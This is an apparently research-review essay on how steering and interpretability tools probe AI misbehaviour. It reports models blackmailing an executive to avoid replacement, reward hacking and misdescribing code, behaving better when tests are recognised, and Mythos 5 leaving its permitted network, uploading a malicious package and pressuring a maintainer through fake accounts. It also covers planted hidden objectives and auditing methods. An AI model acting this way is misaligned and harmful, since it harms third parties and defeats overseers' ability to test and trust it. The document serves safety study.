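Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) covers experiments of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding". They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded the activation pattern characteristic of each emotion as a vector. To check that the vectors responded to more than emotional words, they used prompts in which a user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

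In the staged scenario, the model plays an email assistant named Alex. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced some extreme replies, including "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." The released version rarely blackmails anyone in this test.

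Anthropic's account doesn't mention steering with random directions as a control, but the emotions partly serve as controls for one another. If strong steering in any direction made the model more ruthless, adding "calm" would not have reduced blackmail. The results for anger also depend on what researchers count. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail. Under strong steering, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage, and a program that counted only blackmail would have recorded this as an improvement.

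The same vectors also affected how often the model cheated. Anthropic gave it programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model could pass the tests with a shortcut that worked only for the test numbers, a form of cheating called reward hacking. Adding "desperate" or subtracting "calm" made reward hacking more common. Subtracting "calm" also filled the text with outbursts in capital letters. Cheating rose just as much when the researchers added "desperate", but in some cases the model's reasoning seemed composed and methodical, and someone reading only the text would have seen no sign of the steering that caused the cheating.

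*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes what the vectors represent. Emotions in people and animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and the paper finds no such reorganisation in Claude. This does not change the finding that steering affects blackmail, but it is a reason not to treat the label "desperate" as an explanation of why the model acted. The label comes from the stories the researchers used to find the vector.

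### A smaller test with random directions

*Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State* describes a similar experiment on a much smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. The emotion vector came from 20 pairs of sentences, with each pair describing one situation in a desperate tone and then a calm one. The researcher added two checks, comparing the vector with four random directions of equal size and grading whether each output still made sense.

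| Steering | Blackmail | Coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, strength 2 | 0% | 73% |
| Calm, strength 1 | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Desperate, strength 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Desperate, strength 2 | 0% | 7% |
| Random directions, strength 2 | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail column is badly misleading on its own. Strong steering towards desperation seems to stop the blackmail, as do random directions, but only because the model writes gibberish. At strength 2, the calm direction left most outputs coherent while the random ones left none, so the direction clearly mattered. The researcher ran no random directions at strength 1, where the calm result is cleanest.

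Each setting had only 15 to 20 runs. The percentages are consistent with 15, in which case blackmail fell from 10 runs to 2 under mild steering toward calm and rose from 10 to 12 under mild steering toward desperation. A fall that large would rarely happen by chance, but a rise of two runs easily could. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that calm reduces blackmail in this scenario than that desperation increases it.

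The researcher also trained a probe to predict from the end of the model's reasoning whether it was about to commit blackmail. About 74% of the time, the probe scored a run that ended in blackmail higher than one that didn't. Steering against the probe's direction lowered the blackmail rate only from 67% to between 53% and 60%, a drop small enough to be chance. Ablating the direction from every layer brought the rate to zero, but all 15 outputs were gibberish. The probe's direction had a cosine of about 0.75 with the desperate direction, but the desperate direction did work. The layer and strength that the researcher chose for each may explain the difference.

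### How many runs it takes to measure a change

A single transcript of a steered model committing blackmail is weak evidence, however dramatic it is. If the unsteered model does the same in 22% of runs, about one run in five would have produced such a transcript anyway. Researchers need to compare rates, and the number of runs this takes depends on how rare the behaviour is. If $p_1$ is the rate without steering and $p_2$ the rate with it, the number of runs needed in each group is approximately

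$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For rates of 2% and 4%, the numerator is 0.0196 + 0.0384 = 0.058 and the denominator is 0.0004, so each group needs about 1,140 runs. The table shows how the number of runs needed to detect a doubling grows as the behaviour becomes rarer.

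| Without steering | With steering | Runs in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 44% | 68 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 11,700 |

This is one reason researchers build scenarios that push a model hard towards misbehaviour. A high starting rate of misbehaviour makes changes easier to measure, but these scenarios are less like ordinary work.

Finding no cases has similar limits. If 300 runs contain no blackmail, the 3/*n* rule, also used for erased concepts, puts the rate below about 1%. The formula and the rule both assume independent runs, and 300 runs of one scenario are weak evidence about the rate in a scenario with a different company and secret.

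### Suppressing the recognition of a test

A model may also behave well because it recognises the scenario as a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that came with the model, describes an attempt to find out how much this evaluation awareness affected the model's behaviour. The researchers used 100 honeypots, scenarios that offer a model an apparently unobserved chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence while the company's logging is off. The model said it was probably in a test in over 80% of them, and it did nothing harmful in any of the 100.

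The researchers then steered against 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that introduced a fictional scenario and one that introduced a real one. Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often, and steering against some also made it start taking harmful actions.

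| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

As a control, the researchers steered against ten randomly chosen SAE features on the honeypots. The random features reduced talk of tests by less and produced no harmful actions. If each feature was tested on all 100 prompts, that makes 1,000 runs, which is strong evidence that the best vectors did more than disrupt the model in general. The control is weaker for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because the researchers matched the random features in size only to the other SAE features.

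The size of the effect is less certain. Eight harmful actions in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%, and the highest of 14 results probably overstates that vector's effect. Anthropic notes that even the most effective vector left Sonnet 4.5 below the 11% rate of its predecessor, Sonnet 4. On the honeypots, the difference between 8 or 9 runs and 11 could easily be due to chance. The gap on research sabotage is far too large to be chance, so Sonnet 4.5 improved there for reasons other than the vectors the researchers suppressed.

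One honeypot shows how hard it is to interpret a change in a model's actions. The model plays an assistant whose company has been passing proprietary techniques to students, and a planned maintenance window would let it delete the incriminating files without a record. Without steering, it refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it did its routine work and then deleted the files, without any of the reasoning that usually precedes such an act. The model may have recognised the test in the unsteered run without saying so. But the steering may also have made it carry out every available action without thinking, or impaired its reasoning.

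Some vectors may also mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing them weakens both. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the prompt pairs contain nothing about right and wrong, but can't rule it out. Recognising a test might also remind the model of its principles, without any plan to deceive the testers.

To see whether the features mattered without steering, the researchers had an earlier version of the model respond to each honeypot ten times, for 1,000 responses in all. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted harmful actions only slightly better than chance. The evidence that suppressing these features can change behaviour is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they normally control it.

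### When the surroundings respond

Each honeypot puts the whole situation into one long prompt, so the steered and unsteered runs start from identical text. Real work involves many exchanges, so once steering changes one of an agent's actions, its later actions also depend on how the environment responded.

In a second experiment on Sonnet 4.5, another model, the auditor, invented the setting and kept the scenario going over several turns. Anthropic gave the auditor 50 sets of instructions and used weaker steering, because strong steering made the model break down over longer conversations. Suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of worrying behaviour clearly more than steering random features did. In one scenario, the unsteered model left out user data marked "Do Not Use", but the steered model trained another system on it while stating that this violated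 the rules.

The researchers could compare such scenarios only as averages, because the auditor's messages vary between runs. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, not from pursuing harmful goals on its own. If the auditor pressed harder after a compliant reply, that could have enlarged the difference between the steered and unsteered runs.

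### From Claude Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Anthropic has continued to look for evaluation awareness in its newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings on this model, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model's internals suggested that it privately considered that it might be in a test. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, reports that when the company's researchers steered the same model with emotion vectors, positive emotions increased destructive actions and negative ones reduced them.

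That seems to conflict with the earlier result, in which desperation made blackmail more common, but the two results involve different models and different harmful acts. Reducing the "nervous" vector had also increased blackmail in Sonnet 4.5, which fits the idea that some negative emotions make a model more hesitant. A company that wanted safer behaviour couldn't rely on adding pleasant emotions, and would have to test how each emotion affects each kind of harmful act.

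Anthropic reported that the later Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although evaluation awareness had so far shown only modest effects on behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). An investigator with interpretability tools examined the transcripts of Anthropic's behavioural audit, and a judge model scored them from 1 to 10. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

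A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". This standard is stricter than the one behind the 29% for Mythos Preview, so the two figures don't form a trend. The definition is causal, but the judge model inferred the influence from readouts of ordinary runs. Without a second run in which the awareness is absent, nobody can say what the model would have chosen instead. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of evaluation awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

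An outside test gives one such estimate by changing the prompt rather than the activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) took a honeypot on which Anthropic's models cheat and added one line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%.

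By the formula above, researchers need about 31 runs per group to detect a fall from 34% to 7%, but about 2,400 to detect one from 57% to 53%. The test is therefore good evidence that Fable 5.2 responds to the line in this environment, but it doesn't show that Fable 5.1 ignores it. The experiment was quick and tentative and used only one honeypot, and peralice chose the line because it had been the most telling change in earlier work. Still, the result shows why the evaluation-awareness scores matter. If researchers had used only the prompt with the extra line, they would have measured about a fifth of the cheating that Fable 5.2 did without it.

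Suppressing evaluation awareness could in principle correct for this, and the Sonnet 4.5 experiments are the clearest attempt. But a model with a suppressed feature is no longer the model that users will get. If it misbehaves, the cause may be the missing awareness or damage from steering. If it doesn't, the researchers may have missed other features that also represent awareness.

### Whether logs make harmful actions easy to check

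Actions, unlike topics or tones of voice, leave records, so a program can check, without judging style, whether an agent deleted a file or sent an email. In the honeypot about the students, such a check confirms that the steered model deleted the files. Blackmail is harder to check because the mail log shows that a message was sent, but a person or a judge model has to decide whether it contains a threat.

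Evidence from cybersecurity tests suggests that complete logs are not enough either. In these tests, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string, the flag. A program can check the flag exactly, but the model may have looked it up instead of breaking in. Earlier audits of logs found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs in one case and 3.4% of the successful runs in another. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 tasks with three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating.

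The three figures don't have the same base. Models found the flag in 41.5% of the runs with the ordinary prompt, and in 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of those runs ended in a success that involved cheating. This 15% is the figure to compare with 0.3% of logs. Some of the remaining gap may come from real differences between the models and tasks in each audit, so it doesn't prove that the earlier auditors overlooked cheating on this scale, but it does show that a correct flag is weak evidence of how the model got it.

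Kouremetis also tried to stop the cheating with a strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. This reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure. A program that detected only web searches would therefore have overstated the improvement. Steering a model away from cheating poses the same problem, because it may change how the model cheats as well as how often.

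A model's own account can also mislead people who read the logs. When peralice read runs of Fable 5.2 that automatic graders had marked as cheating, the graders at first seemed wrong, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. A closer look showed that the code used slightly different numbers from the ones the model had reported, and the difference mattered. The evidence was in the log, but finding it required comparing the description with the code.

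### Real prompts and realistic temptations

Researchers can also make the setting more realistic by using real prompts. Before Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent, a team had 24 hours to test it. According to the wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*, one test replayed a week of real prompts from the company's internal coding agents. These prompts lack the invented names and convenient secrets that can reveal that a scenario is staged.

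Replays have the same problem with diverging runs as simulations. The record shows what happened after the original model's action, so if the new model does something else, the researchers have to simulate the result or end the replay. Replays are also a slow way to find rare behaviour. If a model sabotages one task in 10,000, researchers would need to replay about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Very few real inboxes contain proof of an executive's affair, so researchers couldn't use most replays to test whether steering affects blackmail.

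Realistic honeypots are meant to tempt agents in settings that resemble real use. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (November 2026) relayed a report on Siren, a set of realistic simulations that tempt agents to misbehave. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind project, goes further by placing honeypots in four codebases in actual use. For example, an agent might get a chance to disable an oversight mechanism while tidying up the code.

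*AutoHoney* gave models goals that conflicted with their task, through instructions or planted documents. Arbitrary goals, such as promoting mechanical pencils, produced substantial scheming, here meaning covert action in pursuit of the goal. The experiments can therefore show what makes scheming more likely, but not how often a model without a planted goal would scheme. Recognising the test usually suppressed scheming, even in real code, though some models schemed anyway.

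How much the added realism helps depends on whether models still recognise these settings as tests, and to measure that, researchers have to return to the internal readouts. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Replaying real prompts might avoid most of the cues that reveal a test, but a model that can tell tests from real use may rely on cues that no person has noticed.

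## Planted objectives and real incidents

An agent's log records what it did but not why. To test whether a tool can uncover a model's motive, researchers need to know the motive already, so they train a model to have a hidden objective and ask an auditor to find it. Marks and colleagues built such a model from Claude Haiku 3.5 for an auditing game in 2025. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used it to test a tool that translates activations into sentences.

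The planted objective was to please reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the model on text that included fake documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from a harmless one for chocolate in recipes to a dangerous one against advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

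To win, an auditor must find the odd behaviours and also discover that the model knows they exploit errors in reward models. In earlier work, auditing agents did this with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the fake documents. The first SAE may have helped mainly by letting the agents search the training data, which would be of little use if a real model's motive did not come from particular documents.

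### Translating activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation $h$ from one layer at one word and writes a description of it. The second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that help the second, and teaches the second to rebuild more accurately. The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

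$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the second copy always predicted the average.

Without preparation, the first copy writes nonsense. The researchers therefore asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of many passages, and trained both copies on its answers. This raised the score to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. Because of this preparation, the descriptions would probably sound like a model's thoughts even if they were inaccurate.

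A description can score well without being true. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet about a rabbit, one description included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Rebuilding remained nearly as accurate when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, which suggests that the two copies had not developed a private code.

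Anyone can check a claim about the text by reading it. In such checks, claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were right more often than isolated ones. These patterns may not hold for claims about what the model was thinking, which readers can't check against the text.

### Independent checks on the descriptions

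Some descriptions led to evidence that did not depend on the NLA. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the question, and well before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. Those examples are much stronger evidence than the descriptions that prompted the search.

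The researchers also used NLAs to make steering vectors. They edited a description, ran both versions through the second copy, and subtracted one result from the other. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, steering with the difference produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did.

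This supports the claim that the description had identified something the model used. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the vector couldn't have worked just by promoting the word "odd". An earlier test, which turned a rhyme about a rabbit into one about a mouse, succeeded only about half the time and might have worked that way. However, the model's preference for even numbers was fragile and seemed impossible to reproduce through Anthropic's public service.

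Evaluation awareness is harder to confirm because nobody can observe whether a model believes it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the NLA's readings changed when that belief should have changed. The readings suggested awareness more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the prompts were more realistic. They changed as expected under steering too. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the readings suggested awareness at a rate of 16% in a test of destructive coding, 26% on a standard programming benchmark and under 1% in real conversations.

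These percentages depend on a generous counting rule. The researchers took 50 random words from each response and counted the response if the description of any one of them suggested awareness. If each description had a 0.5% chance of suggesting it by mistake, independently of the others, the share of responses counted would be

$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%$$

Errors on that scale are unlikely in real conversations because the rate there is low, but text that resembles a benchmark could cause more of them. The method can also miss awareness. In a blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model openly mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the readings to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model believes it is being tested.

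### How often the auditor found the planted motive

In the auditing game, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the Haiku variant, used whatever tools the researchers allowed, and wrote a report. A judge model marked the report as a win or a loss. Agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The researchers trained the NLA on generic text, which did not teach it about the fictional study, but it started as a copy of the Haiku variant, which had learned about the study from its own training data.

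That is a clear improvement, but the NLA agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. With a 12% win rate, ten independent audits would have a 72% chance of including at least one correct report. The judge in the game can identify that report because it is given the answer, but someone auditing a real model would need other evidence to choose between the ten reports, most of which would probably be wrong.

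The researchers also had an advantage that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias at the layer where they trained the NLA. NLAs from a later layer produced text about some of the model's specific biases but not about reward models. An auditor who had chosen the later layer might have concluded that the biases had no common cause.

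When agents could search the text containing the fake documents, they often found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no benefit. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen, such as chocolate in a recipe, with its motive.

### Whether planted motives are too easy to find

Success on a planted model may be weak evidence of success on a real one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models that researchers gave special properties by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Twenty were trained on false facts, such as wrong rules for baking cakes. Others were trained to give bad advice, express a love of cats or hide a secret word.

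The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated text. For each of the first five positions $j$, they averaged the difference in activations:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{ij}^{\text{tuned}} - h_{ij}^{\text{original}}\right)$$

These differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even on unrelated text. When the researchers added them to the activations, a model with false beliefs about baking wrote about cake, and one trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke. An agent with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times as well at identifying details.

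This probably happens because all the training examples share a theme, so the model learns a constant bias towards it. Removing the difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation. A real motive that arose from many kinds of training might leave no such trace, so a tool that found every planted motive could still miss it.

The suggested remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning examples. This removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model also learned the intended property less well. Researchers may therefore have to choose between planting an objective strongly and planting it realistically. The remedy may also leave other traces that nobody has looked for.

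The objection applies only partly to the Haiku variant, which was not among the 33 models. The agents' low win rates suggest that its objective was not obvious, at least with the tools they had. But it had learned that objective from documents about a single invented study, and objectives that weren't planted are rarely described in a paper.

### Why Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had planted a motive in these models. They were supposed to capture a flag in a simulated network, and their instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside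 systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed those targets were part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's writing alone.

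For the new assessment, the researchers relied mainly on reading the model's actions and written reasoning. They also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there, but they were less certain about those results. In one test, they returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload and added evidence that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates. The share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside its permitted network in about 45% of cases. When they added a line saying outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

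Mythos 5's beliefs about its surroundings therefore seem to have mattered, but only when the evidence was conclusive. The model could recognise weaker evidence in other circumstances. When the researchers showed separate copies of it the same tool results one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

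Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Momentum may explain some of it, since a reminder to stay within the task seemed to matter less the longer the model continued with its plan. The reminder stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

### What the internal readings added

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 privately doubted what it wrote. In 44 of the 234 actions in which the model referred to a simulation, the NLA's description suggested that the environment was real, though the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

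The two results agree, but neither shows that the model knew it was attacking real people. In one example, the model wrote about a simulated payment page while the NLA described a real one. That description may mean only that a working page had loaded. A useful comparison would be how often NLAs describe things as real when a model is in a simulation and says so.

A similar objection applies to the readings for rationalisation. In 103 of 2,430 answers to questions about whether its actions were harmless, the NLA repeatedly described Mythos 5 as making excuses to continue. But the model was writing an argument that its actions were harmless, so the descriptions may just have summarised the text. Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive alongside the other results.

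A similar internal model provided a better comparison. It had broken into other organisations' systems after its intended target shut down. When asked whether it would proceed if it knew the target was real, it often said no but continued anyway. The NLA found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If the second group was the 15 remaining answers to that question, there would be about a 48% chance of finding no sign in it even if the sign were equally common in both groups.

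Anthropic was more confident about Mythos 5 in an earlier safety report, where it said its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware its occasional reckless or destructive actions were transgressive. The later assessment covers different actions and doesn't refute that claim, but it shows that the question was much harder to answer when Anthropic had to explain a particular incident.

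For Claude Opus 4.7, edits to the transcript identified a belief that mattered without any internal readings. This model had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It openly acknowledged that the company was real, but thought the exercise covered it. Anthropic tried adding different kinds of information:

| Information added | Interacted with the company's system | Of these, tried to change, scan or break into it |
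|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| Notice that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Direct message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

*The percentages in both columns are shares of all replays.*

More evidence that the company was real made little difference, but information about permission changed Opus 4.7's actions considerably. This is good evidence that the model acted partly on the assumption that it had permission. It doesn't show why the model made that assumption or whether wanting to finish the task made the assumption more attractive.

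### The attack on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found another incident involving Mythos 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as it usually did at the time. In the worst run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

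The log recorded these actions, but Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute was still unsure when the model had understood that the actions were real. In the transcript, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas".

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested how much this mattered by editing the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during long tasks. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

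After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

Järviniemi and colleagues see this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. They also found that Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated than any other model they tested. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers also use such assistants. All the reasons they judged clearly invalid pointed towards a simulation.

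But the model's answers to separate questions don't show what it recognised while working. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question lets a model put clues together for the first time. Mythos 5 may not have realised that the attack would harm someone until the researchers asked. Järviniemi and colleagues also suggest that its safety training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. In that case, the model could give the right answer when asked without having knowingly ignored it during the attack.

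The NLA readings from the PyPI incident can't show whether the model knowingly disregarded the harm or failed to consider it, since they came from a different run and are ambiguous in the same way. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a reading method that they had tested on both. They could plant each kind of reasoning in a model, but would then have to show that the planted versions resembled the real ones.

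Newer models attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this reflects better training or awareness of being evaluated. In September, Anthropic had found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which supports the training explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a safety test. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.
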